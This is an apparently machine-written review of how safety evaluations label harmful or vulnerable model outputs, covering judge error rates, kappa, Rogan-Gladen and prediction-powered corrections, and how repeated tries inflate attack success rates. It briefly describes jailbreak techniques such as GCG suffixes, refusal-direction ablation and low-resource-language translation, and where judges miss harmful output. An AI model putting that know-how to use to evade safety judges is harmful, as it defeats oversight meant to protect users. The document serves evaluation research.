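# Labeling harmful and vulnerable model outputs when automated judges disagree

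## How a model output gets a safety label

Large language models sometimes write dangerous text or code, such as working instructions for a crime or a login page that lets an attacker into the database behind it. Safety evaluations measure how often this happens. An evaluator sends a model a fixed set of requests, labels each output harmful or safe (for code, vulnerable or secure), and reports the share labeled harmful or vulnerable. Many of the requests are jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's training to refuse. Evaluators usually report jailbreak results as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed.

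An evaluation can produce tens of thousands of outputs, more than people can read, so software does most of the labeling. Any automated system that does this job is a judge. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the judge into the formula for the rate:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the model's response to it, and E is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Different judges can produce different success rates for the same responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the rates from eight judges on one set of responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

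### From request to reported rate

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, illustrates the full labeling process. It starts with 264 plain requests in eleven hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. The benchmark sends each request to a model, first unchanged and then inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play story. A group of language models then follows written instructions to evaluate each response in stages. The first stage checks for a refusal, and the next decodes any encoded text. Two more stages each give a score from 0 to 2, one for whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and the other for whether it gives practical help.

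A fixed rule then turns the scores into a verdict. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts. So in most categories, a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it gets a 0 and a 2 and counts as a violation. The reported rate is the share of responses that violate, which was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Each model also gets a grade, based mostly on how its rate compares with a reference model's.

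MLCommons used human labels on a separate set of 859 responses to choose its judges and measure their errors, but the judges' verdicts on the benchmark's own responses counted toward the rate without human review. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) did use human review. An expert checked code that two scanning tools had flagged and confirmed 82% of one tool's flags and 74% of the other's. This kind of review catches false alarms but can't find a vulnerability in code that neither tool flagged, because the expert never sees that code.

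### What each kind of labeler reads

The crudest judge is refusal-phrase matching. A program searches only the response, looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers and found that the lists of phrases varied from study to study. One well-known list lacks "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words can be counted as a successful attack.

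Phrase matching can also count nonsense as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching scored the attack as successful 96.0% of the time, while a stricter judge did so 2.7% of the time. Of the 50 responses they read, 31 only translated the request back into English. Still, phrase matching costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same response the same label. Erez and colleagues classified 82% of the built-in judges in Garak, a widely used open-source tool for attacking models automatically, as rule-based, a category that includes phrase matching.

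A classifier is a model trained for one labeling task, and its input depends on that training. OpenAI's moderation service scores a piece of text for attributes such as hate or self-harm. It can't determine whether the text answers a forbidden request, so it may miss calm, polite instructions for something terrible. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that takes both a description of the harmful behavior and the response, and labels whether the response is an instance of that behavior.

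An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with criteria, so the prompt determines what it judges. Among the prompts that Ran and colleagues collected, one has the judge decide only whether a text is harmful, without seeing the request. Another includes the request and has the judge decide whether the response answers it or refuses. A third has the judge give a rating from 1 to 10, which the evaluator must turn into a label by choosing a cutoff. A willing but useless reply could easily succeed under the second prompt and fail under the third.

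Static analyzers judge code by searching it for insecure patterns without running it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL converts code into a database that includes a map of how data flows through the program. Researchers then run queries against the database, each targeting one type of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Semgrep, another common analyzer, matches patterns in the code's text and structure, and *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes that it depends heavily on the quality of its rules. Both tools check only for what their queries or rules describe, so they don't establish whether an attacker could break in.

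A human reviewer can read the request, the response and the written guidelines, and can apply any criterion the guidelines contain. Evaluators usually treat the reviewer's answer as the reference label and compare a judge's verdict with it. But human review takes a lot of work. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), one person examined 1,080 code samples, each for a single named weakness, and a second person independently examined only 108 of them.

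### Settling conflicting labels

Adjudication is the procedure that turns conflicting labels for an output into a final one. Under a majority vote, the final label is the one most labelers chose. Escalation sends disputed outputs to a closer review. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a second, blind round of labeling for every output on which the automated verdict and the human label differed. With a third reviewer, two people label every output and another person decides the ones on which they disagree. In discussion to consensus, the reviewers discuss each dispute until they agree. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) has two coders work independently and calculate their agreement before this discussion, which is sensible because they would agree on nearly everything afterwards.

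Many responses get only one label, so there is no disagreement to resolve and no sign of which labels another reviewer would have disputed. In the MLCommons set, nine reviewers labeled the first 40 responses, and a single reviewer labeled each of the other 819.

### A running example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are truly harmful. A judge flags 40 of the harmful outputs and 38 of the safe ones.

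| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The *prevalence*, the true share of harmful outputs, is 5%. The judge flagged 78 of the 1,000 outputs, so the measured rate of harmful outputs is 7.8%. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%; the other ten are misses. Its *specificity*, the share of safe outputs it doesn't flag, is 912 out of 950, or 96%; the other 38 are false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 40 out of 78, or 51%.

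A judge that is right about 96% of safe outputs can still be wrong about nearly half of its flags because safe outputs outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. At that ratio, the 4% of safe outputs it wrongly flags are almost as numerous as the 80% of harmful outputs it correctly flags.

The judge in the example isn't unusually bad. The automated setup behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, which combined three judges, missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the rest. The MLCommons judge had a lower miss rate, 16.4%, but raised false alarms on 37.9% of safe responses. A judge's error rates on one set of outputs may not hold on another. A judge with the MLCommons error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any batch. The same judge flagged 18.65% on the benchmark's jailbreaks, so its error rates there must have been different, perhaps because that set held more plain refusals,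 which are easy to label.

If the 1,000 outputs are responses to attacks and each response counts once, 7.8% is also the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a common version of ASR is instead the share of requests for which the judge flags at least one of several responses. Suppose the 1,000 outputs came from 100 requests with ten tries each. The 78 flags could then fall on as few as 8 requests or as many as 78, so the ASR could be anywhere from 8% to 78%. More tries also raise this ASR. An attack with a 1% chance of success per independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, since 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6.

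### Why accuracy misleads

The judge in the example labels 952 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, so it is 95.2% accurate. A judge that flags nothing is almost as accurate, at 95%, because it labels the 950 safe outputs correctly, even though it misses all 50 harmful ones.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested how well automatic evaluators could judge whether AI agents had followed their policies, and none of them beat a baseline that always answered "compliant". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on data that included 330 responses, 73 of which people had labeled as successful jailbreaks. One well-known LLM judge was 85.5% accurate on those responses, but flagging nothing would have been 78% accurate. The judge's precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were false alarms.

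Precision also needs a baseline. A judge that flags outputs at random has a precision equal to the prevalence, because its flags are a random sample of all outputs. In the running example that baseline is 5%, and the judge's precision of 51% is about ten times better. On one benchmark in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), static analyzers had a precision of 80.0% to 83.3% for code from two Qwen models, but 81.1% to 87.3% of that code was insecure, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a piece of code was insecure.

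Kappa tries to fix this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The term pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.952 in the example. The term pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of flags at random. The judge and the reference labels would then agree on "harmful" with probability 0.078 × 0.05 and on "safe" with probability 0.922 × 0.95, for a total of about 0.880. Kappa is therefore 0.072 / 0.120, or 0.60. For the judge that flags nothing, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, which correctly gives a kappa of 0.

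But kappa also has a drawback, because pₑ depends on the prevalence. In the table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 96%, and only the number of harmful outputs in the 1,000 changes.

| Harmful outputs | Harmful and flagged | Safe but flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 39 | 95.6% | 34% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 95.2% | 51% | 0.60 |
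| 500 | 400 | 20 | 88.0% | 95% | 0.76 |

Accuracy falls and kappa rises from the top of the table to the bottom, even though the judge is the same throughout. When nearly all outputs are safe, two labelers who usually say "safe" will agree most of the time by chance. Little agreement beyond chance is then possible, so a few errors remove much of it and lower kappa sharply.

*MultiBreak* (2026) shows the same pattern in its comparison of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, with human labels on responses from several models. Agreement was 79.2% for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini responses, but kappa was 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini. Since observed agreement was equal, only kappa's correction for chance agreement can explain the gap, so the mix of harmful and safe labels must have differed between the two sets. A judge's kappa on a set that is half harmful is a poor guide to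 its kappa on a set where harm is rare.

### The benchmarks of 2024

Early jailbreak papers measured success in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, and found that under phrase matching, changing the limit on response length could alone shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Three benchmarks released in 2024 were each meant to solve this problem by having everyone use the same judge.

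HarmBench came with written criteria and a classifier to apply them. To build the classifier, HarmBench used GPT-4 to label large batches of responses and trained Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model, on the cases where the two models disagreed. The resulting classifier matched human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for refusal-phrase matching. For copyrighted text, HarmBench uses a separate check that compares hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. The criteria count a clear attempt at a harmful task as a success even if the attempt fails, so a broken keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) still counts. They do this because HarmBench is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill.

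Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted nearly the opposite. They argued that many celebrated jailbreaks produce nothing of use to an attacker, and their LLM judge scores usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A response rated 3 and 5 scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The judge was tested on 1,361 responses against the median rating of five hired labelers. On the 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than the human ratings, and the judge scored them 0.01 higher.

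Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose the judge for *JailbreakBench* by testing six candidates on 300 responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the reference label. Llama-3-70B matched the expert label on 90.7% of responses and GPT-4 on 90.3%. They chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it and nobody can change it without notice. The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful responses, and phrase matching wrongly flagged 64.2% of the safe ones as harmful.

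The field therefore had three standards that defined success differently. Researchers also sometimes use a benchmark's prompts without its judge. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues used HarmBench's requests to compare 24 models but reported a harmfulness score from language models instead of a success rate. Mu tested the judges from all three standards on the same 400 human-labeled responses. StrongREJECT's rubric was 89.5% accurate and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%, while JailbreakBench's prompt had the lowest combined score for precision and sensitivity of the six judges tested. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, was more accurate than all of them at 92.3%, but its developers had assembled the responses used in the test.

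## Statistical theory: how a judge's errors change a reported rate

A judge's flags come from two sources: harmful outputs that it catches and safe outputs that it flags by mistake. Let π stand for the prevalence, Se for the judge's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. Then Se × π is the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) is the share that are safe but flagged. The reported rate, r, is their sum:

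r = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

For the running example this gives 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.078, which matches the 78 flags in 1,000 outputs. Collecting the terms that contain π shows how the reported rate depends on the true one:

r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

The reported rate rises in a straight line with the true rate. In the example, a model that never produced anything harmful would still get a reported rate of 4%, and a model whose every output was harmful would get 80%. Each extra percentage point of real harm adds only 0.76 points to the reported rate. This slope, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to harm.

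Since the line starts too high and ends too low, misses and false alarms must cancel at some prevalence in between. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this prevalence as (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 16.7% for the judge in the example. The judge overstates harm when it is rarer than that and understates it when it is more common. At a prevalence of 50%, the judge would report 42%.

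Labeling more outputs doesn't remove this error. The usual 95% confidence interval around 7.8% runs from about 6.1% to 9.5% with 1,000 outputs, and from 7.6% to 8.0% with 100,000. Neither interval contains the true 5%. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found the same problem outside AI safety when using a language model to label 35,618 job postings as remote or not. Using those labels underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the 95% interval never contained the true value.

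### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for π:

π = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false alarm rate the judge would have on an entirely safe set, then scales up what is left. In the running example, the estimate is (0.078 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.76 = 0.05, which is the true prevalence.

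The recovery is exact because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, evaluators have to estimate these rates from a calibration set, a group of outputs that people and the judge have both labeled.

The estimate falls below zero whenever the reported rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. The judge in the example would flag about 44 outputs on average, but by chance it would flag fewer than 40 about a quarter of the time, which would make the estimate negative. The usual fix is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, setting the estimate to zero when the reported rate is below 3.2%. That threshold came from 3 errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, and one more error would have raised it to 4.3%.

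A reported rate of zero can hide real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a customer-facing AI agent in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the reported rate r is 0, the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity is, so it can't recover any of the 23. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to a subset in which the reported rate was about a thousand times higher, so the error rates it measured hold only within that subset.

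The correction also widens the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

Var ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful outputs in the calibration set. Suppose reviewers label 200 more randomly drawn outputs from the model in the running example and find 190 safe and 10 harmful. The corrected estimate is then 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 62% of the variance.

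Dividing by J² makes the corrected estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, J would be 0.2, and the margin with the same 200 human labels would be about 37 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner, which found that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate. This happens with the example's judge when the prevalence is near 16.7%, because the raw rate is already about right and the correction only adds noise.

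A larger calibration set shrinks the interval, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when the judge's error rates on the evaluated outputs differ from those on the calibration set. The MLCommons judge's error rates changed between its calibration set and the benchmark's jailbreaks, and applying the formula to the reported 18.65% with the calibration-set error rates gives an impossible prevalence of −42%. A smaller change would have given a wrong prevalence that looked plausible.

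When harm is rare, an error in the judge's assumed specificity changes the estimated rate more than an equal error in its assumed sensitivity. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that small errors in sensitivity and in the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) have effects in the ratio π to 1 − π, where π is the prevalence of harm. At 5% prevalence, the ratio is 1 to 19. In the running example, assuming a sensitivity of 79% instead of 80% moves the estimate from 5.0% to 5.1%, while assuming a specificity of 95% instead of 96% lowers it to 3.7%.

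### Comparing two models

Using the same judge for two models makes its errors matter less in a comparison only if its error rates are the same on both. Suppose that Model A is the model from the running example and Model B produces 100 harmful outputs in 1,000, twice as many. Model B's harmful content is hidden in long stories, and the judge catches only 40% of it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
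| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's specificity | 96% | 96% |
| Harmful and flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Safe but flagged | 38 | 36 |
| Reported rate | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Corrected with Model A's error rates | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Model B looks slightly safer than Model A, even though it is twice as harmful. A Rogan-Gladen correction that uses the judge's error rates on Model A for both models keeps them in the wrong order and makes the result look more trustworthy. Only a separate calibration set for Model B reveals that the judge's error rates differ between the models.

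Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues also point to a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

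Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators skip this step. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The judge therefore labeled answers as correct or incorrect instead of harmful or safe, but the algebra is the same. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero.

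The correction made things worse because the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by J, so a small J turns it into a large bias. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler suggests reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, as warning signs, but these can't guarantee that a comparison is sound. On the math questions, the two models were nearly tied and the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring ΔJ also requires human labels for every model, which cancels much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared calibration set attractive.

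### Counting any flag as a success

When one flag among several responses is enough to count a request as a success, more tries raise the ASR partly because they give the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge has a false-alarm rate f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K safe responses is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one harmless response is 9.6% in 10 tries and 63% in 100. For the judge in the running example, which has a false-alarm rate of 4%, the chances are 34% and 98%. A judge that evaluators have validated on single responses may therefore be unfit for checking whether any of many tries produced a harmful response.

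The formula's weak point is its assumption that a judge's errors are independent across tries. If a judge always wrongly flags the responses to 1% of requests and never errs on the others, the false rate stays at 1% however many tries there are. Real judges probably fall between independent errors and this extreme, since responses to the same request tend to resemble each other.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of tries can matter. In their main benchmark, Llama 2-7B had an ASR of 0% on 50 harmful requests sent without any jailbreak, under both phrase matching and an LLM judge. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the ASR rose to 100% under phrase matching and 50% under the LLM judge. Some of those successes may be real, since a model that usually refuses can still comply occasionally. But even if every response were safe, a judge that checked all 100 responses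 to each request and wrongly flagged 0.7% of them would also produce an ASR of about 50%. The responses included incoherent and unrelated text, and without reference labels there is no way to tell how much of the 50% is real.

Unequal numbers of tries make comparisons between attacks unfair even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries per request, and the older one had only one. In their own experiment, they simply sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

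*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusts for false alarms by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which makes many slightly altered attempts, had the lowest ASR after the adjustment. The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. At the running example's precision of 51%, at least one of three flagged responses is truly harmful about 88% of the time, if the flags are independent. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than single tries, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses.

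### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. It starts from the judge's rate on a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a small random sample that people have also labeled:

π = r − (1/m) × Σ (judge's label − human label)

The sum runs over the m outputs in the human-labeled sample, and each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe.

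Suppose the judge flags 7.8% of the 1,000 outputs in the running example. Reviewers then label 200 more outputs from the same model and find 12 harmful ones. The judge flags 18 of these 200 outputs, of which 10 are harmful and 8 are false alarms. It overcounts by 6 in 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 7.8% − 3.0% = 4.8%. The human labels alone would have given 12 in 200, or 6%. The judge's labels are useful here because the judge flagged 9% of the sample but only 7.8% of the large set, which hints that the sample happened to contain more harm than usual.

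How much to trust that hint should depend on how good the judge is. A later version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, called PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

π = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the value that makes the variance smallest, about 0.42 in this example, which gives an estimate of 5.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to the running example, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 further verdicts from the judge, their formulas give these approximate margins:

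| Method | 95% margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points |

Two of the three corrections do worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, and evaluators would need about 290 human labels instead of 200 to match its margin of error without the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be when the labels are binary. PPI++'s advantage is less certain with few human labels, because evaluators must also estimate λ from them.

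Prediction-powered inference works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, but people must label a random sample of the same kind of outputs as those in the large judge-labeled set. A sample of only flagged outputs would contain none of the judge's misses. Farahat chose this type of correction for the job postings because the language model's errors depended on pay. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught.

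Rogan-Gladen can use a calibration set with a different prevalence, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the running example's judge on 100 harmful and 100 safe outputs. The judge flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 4 of the safe ones, so it undercounts harmful outputs by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8 points to the reported rate and give 15.8%, more than three times the true rate of 5%. Rogan-Gladen would use the sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 96% from the same data and give the true rate.

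### Tests on language-model judges

Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan-Gladen because evaluators often reuse an old calibration set whose mix of labels differs from the new data. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, with 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every true rate. In another simulation, they fixed the test set's true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan-Gladen did not. The simulation held the judge's error rates constant, as Rogan-Gladen requires.

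Chen and colleagues simulated the opposite situation, in which the calibration set is a random sample of the data. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On real data, they were roughly three times as wide. In that test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and each method was given human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The simulations didn't go below 10% prevalence or above 80% specificity, so they didn't test the combination of rare harm and high specificity that many safety evaluations involve.

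PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen on biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true value.

Shen and colleagues tested their method directly on safety labels. It estimates the prevalence, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, and uses human-labeled data to limit the judge's two error rates to a plausible range. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. In a test estimating how often an older model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the average squared error was about 9% lower than for PPI++ and similar methods. A version that allowed for different error rates at different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. If the range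 is too narrow to include the true error rates, the bias remains no matter how much data evaluators collect.

All of these methods need human labels, so evaluators could instead have people label a random sample and report the rate in that sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan-Gladen correction beats this simpler method, assuming the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. At a prevalence of 5%, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% each. On chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human labels at the rates relevant to that task, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

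Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked the same question with newer models. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs, and calculated how many human labels each pair would need for a given precision. Even with the best possible split of labels between correct and incorrect answers, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample by hand.

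## Experiments that change the judge or the wording

If a reported rate measures something about a model, it shouldn't change much when an evaluator switches to another reasonable judge, or when the model gives the same content in a different style. Researchers have tested this by giving the same outputs to different judges, and by keeping the content fixed while changing its wording or the other text the judge reads with it.

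Changing the judge or the wording can reveal unstable labels without any reference labels. When two judges give the same output opposite labels, one of them must be wrong by any single standard. So if two judges disagree on a share D of the outputs, their error rates add up to at least D, and at least one judge is wrong on D/2 or more. Reference labels can show which judge that is, but only by the standard of the people who made them. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because two judges can make the same mistake.

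### Eight judges on the same responses

Most researchers who report an ASR don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an ASR, but only five wrote their own definition of harm. With some overlap, 23 took a definition from earlier work and 18 relied on whatever the judge model considered harmful. Another 23 gave no definition.

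To find out how much this matters, the researchers applied eight judges from those papers to the same responses. They attacked two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset the reviewed papers reused most. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-optimized string of text to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. The first author labeled all 1,040 GCG responses and counted 48 as successful attacks.

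| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Misses (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
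| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, rating from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), counting 918 as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks (81%) that the human labels count as successful.

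The GPT-4o judge that rated responses from 1 to 5 made 16 misses and 16 false alarms. Because these canceled out, its ASR over both models was 4.6%, the same as in the human labels, even though a third of its flags were wrong.

The choice of judge could reverse the comparison between the two models. The human labels show little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, though this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation service made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%, and that gap was significant. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation service flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels count as failed attacks. Phrase matching identified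 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons.

Large differences remained when the judge changed. Refusal-direction ablation had a far higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, though on Llama 3 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

The misses, false alarms and kappas depend on one person's labels. The first author wrote the guideline after a trial round of labeling and then kept it unchanged. For requests about weapons or hacking, steps toward the goal count as a success even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the content must be able to cause harm, so an obvious joke doesn't count. Another annotator or guideline might have ranked a different judge first.

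### Three sources of disagreement

*What Counts as Attack Success?* attributes the disagreements to different criteria, judge errors and scoring choices. Different criteria divided the judges when Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. Criteria also explain many of the moderation service's misses. The service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests.

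The moderation service's flags on refusals are errors, because no sensible definition of a successful attack includes a refusal, even one that mentions a bomb.

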